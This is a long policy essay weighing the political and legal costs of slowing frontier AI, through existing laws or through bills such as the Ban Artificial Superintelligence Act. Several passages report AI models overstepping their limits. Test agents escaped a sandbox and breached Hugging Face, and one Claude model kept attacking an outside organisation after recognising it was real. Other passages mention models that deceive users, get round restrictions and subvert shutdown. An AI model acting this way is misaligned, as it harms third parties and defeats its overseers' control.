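# Slowing Advanced AI by Changing Existing Laws and Rights: The Political and Legal Costs

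## What slowing AI would ask people to give up

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies do most of that work, largely under laws written for other purposes, such as copyright, zoning, immigration and competition law. A slowdown is any lasting drop in the pace of frontier development. Some slowdowns would need no change in the law (investors might lose interest, for example), but a deliberate one probably would, and people have started businesses, invested savings and chosen careers based on current law.

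### How a frontier model comes to exist

A company raises money and spends much of it on AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic that models need. It runs tens of thousands of them in data centres that can draw as much power as a town. It also gathers data, including web pages, books, computer code, images and, increasingly, text that earlier models wrote. Training is the computation that produces a model from this data. Software feeds the model a stretch of data, compares the model's guess about what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that later guesses improve. The company then trains the model further on tasks and human ratings, tests it, and decides whether to release it. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

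The final training run behind a released model takes a small share of a developer's computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, machine-generated data and unreleased models. Using stock-market filings, they calculated shares of 22.6% and 12.3% for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures cover only three companies and measure dollars, not arithmetic operations. They still matter for the design of compute thresholds, which set the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A threshold that counts only the final run could leave most research spending unregulated.

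Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. For models of the GPT-4 generation, they found that the largest expenses were chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each. The research group Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

No US federal statute requires a permit to train an AI system, but different laws govern each of these inputs. Chips are property, and a US company may buy as many as it can pay for; the main federal limits concern exports. Data centres need land, water and electricity, so zoning boards, utility commissions and environmental agencies influence where and how fast they are built. Copyright law governs the copying of books, articles and pictures for training, though the US defence of fair use permits some copying without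 permission. Privacy law and websites' terms of service cover much of the remaining data. Many researchers need visas, all of them work under employment and trade-secret law, and the First Amendment protects much of what they publish. Securities law regulates how companies raise capital, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, considered how someone might reduce a laboratory's supply of roughly the same inputs. He called his list underdeveloped, and it is a brainstorm rather than an argument, but it shows how many existing branches of law could be used to slow AI. Privacy and intellectual-property rules would cut off data, while export controls and chip tracking would restrict computing power. He also listed visa vetting, secrecy rules for research, liability, expropriation, and antitrust "or its absence".

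Visa and employment rules are becoming less effective ways to slow AI, because they apply to researchers and not to models that do researchers' work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The closer companies come to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, the more any law meant to slow AI would have to target chips, electricity and money.

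### Enforcing a right and withdrawing one

An entitlement is something the law lets a person, company or government do, own or claim. Examples include a novelist's claim to payment when someone copies her book, a start-up's freedom to train a model on its own chips, and a county's power to refuse a building permit.

Proposals to slow AI by law often conflate two things a government can do with entitlements. One is to enforce or enlarge a right that somebody holds against AI developers. Suppose a court rules that training on a novel without permission infringes copyright. The developer pays damages and may lose a dataset, but under the ruling it never had the right to copy the novel. The novelist then decides whether to allow the training, and may well sell a licence, in which case training continues at a higher price.

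A government can also withdraw a right that developers or users now have. If Congress forbids training above some threshold, a company can no longer do something that was legal the day before, and it can't buy permission back from any private person. The company can also take its grievance to court, because the government itself took the right away.

Whether a copyright law takes away an existing freedom depends on the case law. If courts settle that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use and Congress then reverses them, the new statute would give authors a right by taking a freedom from developers. Developers who had invested in reliance on the earlier rulings would call that a withdrawal, with some justification.

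A second distinction concerns a rule's purpose. A direct restriction is aimed at frontier development, such as a limit on training. An indirect restriction is made for another purpose, such as copyright or worker protection, but may also slow development. Indirect restrictions often enforce rights and direct ones often withdraw them, but there are exceptions. A county that freezes data-centre permits to save water imposes an indirect restriction by withdrawing a builder's freedom. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule is aimed directly at AI developers, but it would work by giving injured people a new claim.

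The table sets out what each group stands to lose. No single law would impose all of these losses.

| Group | What they have now | What they could lose | What would take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Freedom to train on chips they own or rent, and to choose release dates | Large training runs, free use of copied works, control over release | Training limits, copyright rulings, licensing |
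| Investors | Shares, chips and data centres priced for fast progress | Part of that value | Any slowdown that works |
| Authors | Copyright claims against developers | Licence fees, if developers stop buying data; room to quote and parody, if courts narrow fair use for everyone | A pause; a broad copyright ruling |
| Workers | Jobs in building and supplying data centres; AI tools that raise their output | Those jobs, and better tools | Building freezes, training limits |
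| Consumers | Cheap access to steadily improving models | Earlier access to better models and to whatever medicine they yield | Training limits, release approvals |
| Researchers | Freedom to publish, and to build on models that others publish | Some of both | Publication controls, limits on open models |
| Local governments | Tax revenue from data centres, and power over land use | The revenue, or the power | A building freeze; federal pre-emption, meaning the displacement of state law by federal law |

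Authors and workers benefit from many indirect restrictions, since copyright and labour law exist to protect them, but a halt to training could cost them money too. A fall in AI share prices would also hurt pension savers who have never thought of themselves as backers of AI. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is held in those shares.

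Consumers' losses are harder to estimate because they lie in the future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs Anthropic and has an interest in the claim, but he makes it in an essay calling for slower progress. If he is even partly right, some patients would die because of the delay. Amodei responds that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

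Researchers outside the big companies depend on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. In the summer of 2026 an open letter defended the tradition of building on existing technology. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. The company published its own position three days later, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs. Even that narrower rule would take a method away from small laboratories that train on other models' outputs.

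### Legal cost and political cost

A restriction's legal costs are the burdens and losses that result from court challenges to it. Litigation takes years and money, and a judge may suspend the rule in the meantime. The court may then strike down the rule, in which case the government's effort will have produced no slowdown. It may also find a taking, which is a government seizure of property, or a regulation so severe that the US Constitution requires compensation, and the public would have to pay. Bad precedent would do the most lasting damage. If a state banned the publication of model weights and lost on free-speech grounds, courts could use the ruling to strike down milder rules that nobody had challenged yet.

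Political costs are the losses that people risk outside the courts when they pass a restriction or campaign for it. They may lose votes, provoke organised opposition from those the restriction would hurt, or use up goodwill they need for something else. A legislature can often lower the legal cost by accepting a higher political one, or the reverse. Paying chip owners for idle hardware would weaken a takings claim, but it would mean asking taxpayers to compensate some of the richest companies in the world. Exempting existing data centres would calm their owners but leave most of the computing power running.

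### From a 2022 essay to the bills of 2026

*Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace, counts as slowing anything from a general fall in funding to a halt on particular kinds of work until researchers could be confident it was safe. Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed all of these options without much thought. She argued that such restraint is ordinary. Human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research all move far more slowly than they could because of concerns about safety or ethics, sometimes without any agreement between countries.

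In one of Grace's examples, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. An ordinary rule can evidently hold back a valuable technology for a generation, and the delay can do terrible harm. Grace also reported the usual objections that a slowdown would fall mainly on the United States and let less careful developers elsewhere get ahead, and that campaigning for one would alienate friendly researchers inside the laboratories.

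The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they would not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, no laboratory paused, and companies went on accelerating with vast investments in infrastructure. The letter had asked competing firms for a voluntary sacrifice, and no law changed to make them comply. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

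By the summer of 2026 they were no longer weak. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The test instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. The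 UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing on 4 August, and Meta also disclosed one.

The incidents caused little measurable damage but had a much larger political effect, partly because the companies were already uneasy. Anthropic had called in June for a way to pause development worldwide. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI if that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed too. Amodei's essay followed in September, and within days Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed his call to slow AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

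Not everyone saw this as a sacrifice. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that holds every company in its place harms the leader least. President Trump rejected a slowdown for a different reason. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

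Congress had drafted many AI bills by then but had passed no new law. Eleven had cleared committee in the House over the summer, including one that would impose audit and incident-reporting duties on advanced developers, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition cited the summer's incidents and called for binding safety standards set by government, with states free to go further. It did not ask for a slowdown, but mandatory testing before release would take away some of developers' control over timing. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed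 a much stronger measure, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

By December, after the November elections, three more developed proposals were before Congress. Hashim and colleagues call the draft SAFE AI Act the first to address the pace of development directly, because it would let a federal agency hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

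People who have thought about these trade-offs fall into roughly four camps. Some would enforce and extend existing laws, especially copyright, labour and consumer law, and welcome whatever delay results. Others want legislatures to stop the most advanced development, either with a pause until stated conditions are met or with a ban that has no planned end. Supporters of regulated pacing would let development continue only as fast as outside evaluators and governments can check that it is safe. Opponents of a slowdown argue that the forgone benefits, the ground lost to China and the damage to existing rights would outweigh the value of the delay.

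## The case for using existing laws to slow AI

People who want to slow AI can use existing laws without waiting for Congress. An author can sue over copied books, a family can sue over a death they blame on AI, and a union can bargain over how an employer uses AI. Each action makes AI a little more expensive to develop or riskier to sell. Supporters hope that enough of these actions together would slow AI long before Congress passes a law meant to do so.

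The case for using existing laws rests mostly on timing. A plaintiff with a lawyer and a plausible claim can sue without waiting for a new law, which must pass both chambers of Congress, usually needs the president's signature, and often requires years of rule-making afterward. In Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a conference transcript, Blake Reid counted more than 50 high-stakes copyright suits over generative AI begun in the United States in the two years before November 2025. He put the potential statutory damages, which a winner can collect without proving a financial loss, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other plaintiffs blame chatbots for suicides and violence. Rulings in those cases could force companies to tighten their safeguards without new legislation, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026).

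Supporters also think courts are harder for industry to capture than legislatures. Lobbyists can weaken a bill while legislators draft it, but a company facing a lawsuit can only try to win or settle. A judge deciding whether a firm copied a particular book doesn't need to decide whether AI could cause human extinction, so people who disagree about that risk can back the same plaintiff. Some supporters cite the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Because these suits mostly enforce existing rights, they give developers little basis for a takings claim.

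### From forum posts to court filings

By late 2022, people worried about AI risk were discussing the idea of slowing AI by restricting its training data. On 10 December, thehalliard (2022) asked about the legal options in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* and suggested a law that would stop companies from scraping the work of anyone who had refused consent. The only commenter who answered pointed out that website owners could already use a robots.txt file to ask automated collectors to stay away.

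Others wanted to pay for artists' lawsuits, much as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for the case that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. They hoped for a precedent that would force developers to license their training data. By 2023 supporters had a more ambitious plan to start with a copyright case in the European Union and then use employment, product-safety and environmental law. Artists were also organising for their own reasons. *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* (Combrinck, 2025) reports that the Concept Art Association crowdfunded over $270,000 to hire a lobbyist in Washington.

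A strict licensing rule would shrink the supply of data. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, and found that fewer than 0.01% of its images were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. A developer who needed advance permission would have to find the owners of nearly all the other images or do without them. The researchers think an opt-out rule, under which developers may use a work until its creator objects, would be more practical and distort the data less. It would presumably also slow developers less.

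A third proposal was to help people harmed by AI to sue. Supporters reasoned that each case would warn investors and new entrants that AI products carry legal risk, and so reduce investment in the field. Several organisations now bring such cases but give a different reason. Tech Justice Law filed the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company in autumn 2024, on behalf of Megan Garcia, and its *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the group's aim as products that are "safe by design". Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* says that the group helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, and that it hopes they will set precedents. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff concerned about jobs and culture in Hawaii explains a federal suit that relies on ordinary product-liability law, including the duty to warn customers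 of dangers.

The 2022 and 2023 proposals most closely resemble the work of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* calls the first nonprofit of its kind devoted to safe AI. (Impact litigation means bringing cases chosen for their effect on the law.) In summer 2026, LASST led a group of safety organisations, child-safety advocates, legal scholars and entertainment trade associations in defending a California law on training data. The law requires developers to publish only a high-level summary of the data they used, but Elon Musk's company xAI says this violates its right to free speech. A district judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) lists LASST's brief as filed. A disclosure rule does not slow AI development by itself, but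 it could help authors learn which developers to sue.

Garcia and the companies settled her case in January 2026, a little over a year after she sued. That is faster than Congress has acted, but AI can change a lot in that time, and the case produced no verdict. Max Tegmark, a physicist and safety advocate, told Axios that such suits could lead to required testing for specific harms before release. He conceded that this was narrower than the testing some advocates want, but thought the cases could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated".

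### Creators and unions as allies

The alliance that some safety advocates wanted in 2022 now exists, at least on paper. In March 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside safety groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The topics of its 34 principles include human control, concentration of power and corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The coalition was still active in September, when Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on plans for a joint event with the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

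But people can sign a list of principles without agreeing on any particular restriction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears, and the unions disagree among themselves. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June 2026 was down nearly 8% from a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Data centres have been a vital source of work for electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Their unions have led opposition to building moratoriums, and a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March.

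The teachers' union trains educators with money or help from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, does not support a national moratorium on data centres, though she had appeared at the event where Sanders presented a bill for one. The president of the office workers' union has argued that labour should oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, adds that some leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members. So safety advocates can find allies in some unions, but probably not in labour as a whole, and some of the most powerful unions are on the other side.

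### Barnett's argument against the alliance

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (26 December 2022), Matthew Barnett warned readers of the online forum LessWrong against pursuing a slowdown this way. He used "neo-luddites" for people who oppose AI to protect their livelihoods, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Artists had just staged a mass protest on ArtStation, a site where they display their work. Barnett sympathised with many of Katja Grace's arguments for delay, and he did not object to people telling the artists, in effect, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". He objected to safety advocates promoting the artists' own policies as better than nothing.

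Barnett first argued that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be worth a great deal, and that society should not give it up to protect some workers' incomes. A commenter called c.trout doubted that it would be worth so much and wanted voters to decide what kinds of working life to preserve. Another, scasper, replied that the worst harm from image generators was probably not imitation of artists' styles but fake sexual images used for harassment and blackmail. Barnett's argument won't settle the question for anyone who thinks AI might kill people, since cheap entertainment would hardly outweigh that. He now puts far more weight on benefits, but of a different kind. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) favours faster development because of the medical and economic gains he expects for people alive today.

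Barnett's second premise was that rules artists choose to protect themselves would slow the dangerous parts of AI research only by coincidence. A rule that blocks only data, for example, lets computing power and algorithms keep improving. He wanted "differential" progress, meaning rules that hold back dangerous capabilities more than safety work. He also mentioned the risk of an overhang, a build-up of unused resources that lets AI leap forward when a restriction ends.

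The commenters criticized this premise more strongly than any other. Lauro Langosco thought the obvious first effect of any strong restriction on data would be to slow AI, and that its effects on safety research were speculative and probably smaller. Scasper argued that even limits on image generators would help, by cutting the revenue of companies that also do riskier work and by creating precedents that courts could apply to other models. Jsevillamol asked people to look at specific policies, suggesting that labelling AI-made content seemed slightly good for safety but that stronger copyright might encourage companies to build and sell better datasets, which would speed up AI. Chris Leong worried that copyright rules would slow responsible Western projects but not less careful ones elsewhere.

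Langosco is right about a strong enough restriction, but creators mostly ask for consent and payment, and a rich developer can provide both without stopping. Experience with data centres also supports Barnett. Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI himself, notes that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He argues that restrictions on new buildings mostly make AI slower and more expensive for users while the training runs continue. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked centres elsewhere. That estimate concerns buildings and is little guide to copyright or liability, but it shows how popular opposition to AI can have almost no effect on frontier development. Schneier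 on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) suggests that companies can tolerate losing a good share of these fights, and that the fights distract opponents from what the companies really want.

The third premise was that bad rules could make it harder to align AI, meaning to make it reliably do what people intend. Barnett imagined that if Congress let companies train only on very permissively licensed work, such as books in the public domain, a model would talk like someone from more than 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose access to particular datasets they needed for safety work. Quintin Pope agreed, because language models learn human values largely by imitating human writing, and fewer writers would pass on a narrower set of values.

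The replies weakened this argument more. C.trout had not heard artists ask for a total ban on training with copyrighted work, or writers ask for limits on the vast amount of ordinary web text. Jsevillamol expected the most useful alignment data, such as ratings and direct feedback, to be private anyway. Scasper asked why a data rule would hurt alignment researchers more than everyone else, since a rule that hurt both equally would still gain time. The findings of Shcherbakov and colleagues partly support Barnett, because filtering images by licence introduced severe bias. But that is an argument against requiring advance permission when there is no practical way to buy it, and such a rule is the least likely outcome.

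Vanessa Kosoy gave the most careful answer, which favoured neither side outright. She compared how much computing power and data would be needed in three cases: for today's crude methods to produce very powerful AI by accident, which she expected to be unsafe; for better algorithms to build powerful AI with no attempt to make it safe; and for better algorithms to build a safe version. She guessed that today's methods would need the most. If so, a limit just below that amount would prevent them from producing unsafe AI by accident and still allow safe AI. A stricter limit could make safe AI impossible, and if governments then relaxed it gradually, developers would be able to build the unsafe version before the safe one. She called the overall conclusion uncertain. If existing laws restrict AI only indirectly, the limit will depend on judges who are deciding other questions.

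Finally, Barnett feared that poor rules would be hard to replace. Dzoldzaya, a commenter, thought it foolish to expect near-optimal regulation at the first attempt, and would support any rule that was better than none after accounting for the risk of getting stuck with it. Scasper's hope that copyright precedents might later restrain other kinds of AI depends on rules being hard to replace, which is what worried Barnett.

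Barnett allowed an exception if very powerful AI were less than five years away, in which case helping friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". Those five years end in December 2027. Models have already broken into live systems and write most of one leading developer's code, so a supporter of such rules could reasonably argue that the exception applies now. Barnett also predicted that people would get later chances to regulate AI because of the danger itself. That has held up fairly well, since Congress has several such proposals before it, although none is law. Advocates who can campaign for those bills have less reason to settle for a copyright rule.

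David Manheim complained that the post discouraged alliances without saying which ones were bad. Barnett replied that he would not fund the artists' lobbying group, for example, but was not asking anyone to refuse all cooperation. This modest conclusion mostly holds up. His strongest argument is that such laws are poorly aimed, followed by the worry that we could get stuck with them. The alignment argument applies only to extreme data rules, and the value of cheap entertainment matters little compared with a serious danger.

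### The honesty objection

If slowing frontier AI were a good aim and a broad copyright ruling would achieve it, would it be honest to campaign for the ruling because of extinction risk? Barnett called the deeper kind of alliance possibly "mildly dishonest" and thought it more transparent to regulate AI for one's actual reason.

Mixed motives are common in politics and not dishonest in themselves. An environmental group might want to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while the neighbours want to stop it because it would spoil their view. If the developer skipped the planning process, the group can support the neighbours' lawsuit without lying, and the neighbours' claim is sound regardless of who funds it. Similarly, someone who believes authors deserve payment can say so and add that they would also welcome a slowdown in AI.

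It becomes dishonest when the advocate doesn't believe the argument, or hides the real reason from people who would object to it. A useful test is whether the advocate would still think the rule fair if it had no effect on the speed of AI. Someone who tells a court or a legislature that training on books is theft, but privately thinks it harmless, fails that test, as does someone who repeats a false statistic because it helps. For this reason, Masley refuses to endorse exaggerated claims about data centres' water and energy use. He also thinks these claims do practical harm, because people who have come to see AI as a wasteful toy will find it hard to believe that it is dangerous.

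A narrower fair-use defence would harm bystanders even if its supporters were open about their motives. It would restrict researchers, small developers and makers of future tools that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns against using anxiety about AI as a pretext for weakening fair use. People who support a copyright rule for safety reasons should explain those losses, which they can't do if they describe the rule only as justice for authors.

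### After the plaintiffs are paid

Even honest allies may want different outcomes from a lawsuit. Authors sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books to train Claude, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, and reports that it is considered the largest copyright recovery ever. The settlement ended the authors' dispute but did nothing for people worried about what Claude's successors might do, and Anthropic kept building them. The payment equals about 0.2% of what US companies are spending on data centres this year, which Schneier on Security puts at three-quarters of a trillion dollars.

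Most of these cases may also settle. EFF, which sides with developers on the law, calls the copyright litigation "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". It also argues that private licences favour the richest and earliest developers, because smaller rivals and non-profits can't afford them. If that is right, many settlements could leave the companies that safety advocates most want to slow with fewer competitors.

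Workers' interests can diverge from those of AI safety advocates in the same way. A union might drop its opposition in return for retraining, job guarantees or a share of the profits, and it would be serving its members by doing so. Some supporters reply that creators want the right to refuse the use of their work, not just payment, and this is true of many creators. But creators can sell that right, and it gives an author control only over her own books, not over the rest of a training run.

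Under American professional rules, the client decides whether to settle, even if someone else pays the lawyer, so a person who funds a lawsuit for safety reasons can't prevent a settlement. Settlements set no precedent, so a funder who wants a ruling would have to find plaintiffs who also want one and will keep turning down settlement offers until they get it.

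## The case for a legal pause or ban

A developer that settles with an author can still train its next model. Supporters of a pause or ban want legislatures to forbid that training, whether or not the developer has wronged anyone. They accept that this would cost a great deal of money and override rights that companies now have. They think this is justified because the risk includes human extinction, and they expect the same restrictions to cost more, or stop working, once somebody has built a dangerous model.

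### The argument from extinction

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, makes the argument at length. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Automatic training, rather than a programmer, would set the weights that determine such a system's behaviour. No engineer can inspect those weights to learn what the system will try to do, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Developers already struggle to stop current models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in tasks and giving forbidden answers to people who phrase a request cleverly, and these are easier problems. People can usually correct a mistake with today's models, but they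 might not get the chance with a system that could overpower them.

Scher and colleagues don't think licensing would solve this, because regulators don't know how to make a superintelligence safe either. They conclude that governments should stop anyone from building one until somebody knows how to make it safe, even if that takes decades.

This argument doesn't require certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance means 800 million expected deaths, and most losses of profit or growth look small in comparison. They add that governments routinely impose strict rules, such as those on nuclear plants, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

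The 10% figure is a judgement, and many experts would put it lower. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The rest presumably saw a smaller chance. But even a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths, so the exact figure matters less than how much of the risk a law would remove. A pause that foreign rivals ignored would have many of the same drawbacks and remove little of the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian government. They think the current race is riskier still, but someone could accept all of their arithmetic and disagree about that.

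Supporters want a law because they don't expect companies to stop voluntarily. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. A company that stops alone loses customers and leaves the danger about the same. Still, several companies have promised to stop under some conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises, and they cite the summer's break-ins as evidence that it is time to do so.

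### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which he and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a permanent ban on some systems with a temporary pause on others.

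*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing the bill's text, that the ban covers two kinds of superintelligence. One kind outperforms people at most mental tasks or in most fields. The other could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it, even if people still outperformed it at most things.

The sponsors' first definition was broader. Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra that same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about human level. If he was right, that definition would have outlawed Astra. The bill the sponsors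 introduced covers only systems that exceed human performance.

The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence if they display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which comes first, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sponsors also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of what they wanted to ban when they announced the bill.

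If a system displayed even one listed trait, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. Developers would lose the freedom to build such systems and use them in their own work, and investors would lose the freedom to fund them. The ban on possession would affect a much larger group. A university or hobbyist who had downloaded an open-weight model would have to give it up if it displayed a listed trait.

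The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, a little under half the limit. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that the next model is safe. A Senate that disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm officials, while an administration friendly to them could hire quickly, write weak rules and end it within months.

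After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Developers now need no such permission, and the department could refuse it. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. If officials destroyed a model that a company had paid billions to train, the company would probably claim compensation for a taking.

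Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty", and shareholders who had made none of the decisions would lose too.

The bill has support from some of the people whose work it would stop. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, expects an existential catastrophe on the current path and would welcome a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is a weaker demand than a permanent ban.

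### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Schlangen's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would ban AI that frontier companies are developing now. In announcing the bill, the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", and both abilities are on the list of precursors. Schlangen also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen points out that the bill covers a system that automates research however little it speeds research up, so such a system would be covered even if people disputed whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating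 research.

Casar spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which has a computing limit, but much less clear for the precursor ban, since a small model can deceive people as well as a large one. The sponsors could accept Schlangen's reading and reply that today's models are too dangerous to keep. That would be consistent, but they would be asking millions of people to give up tools they already use, and they should tell voters so. More modestly, they could define each trait by a measured level of ability and set that level above that of current models.

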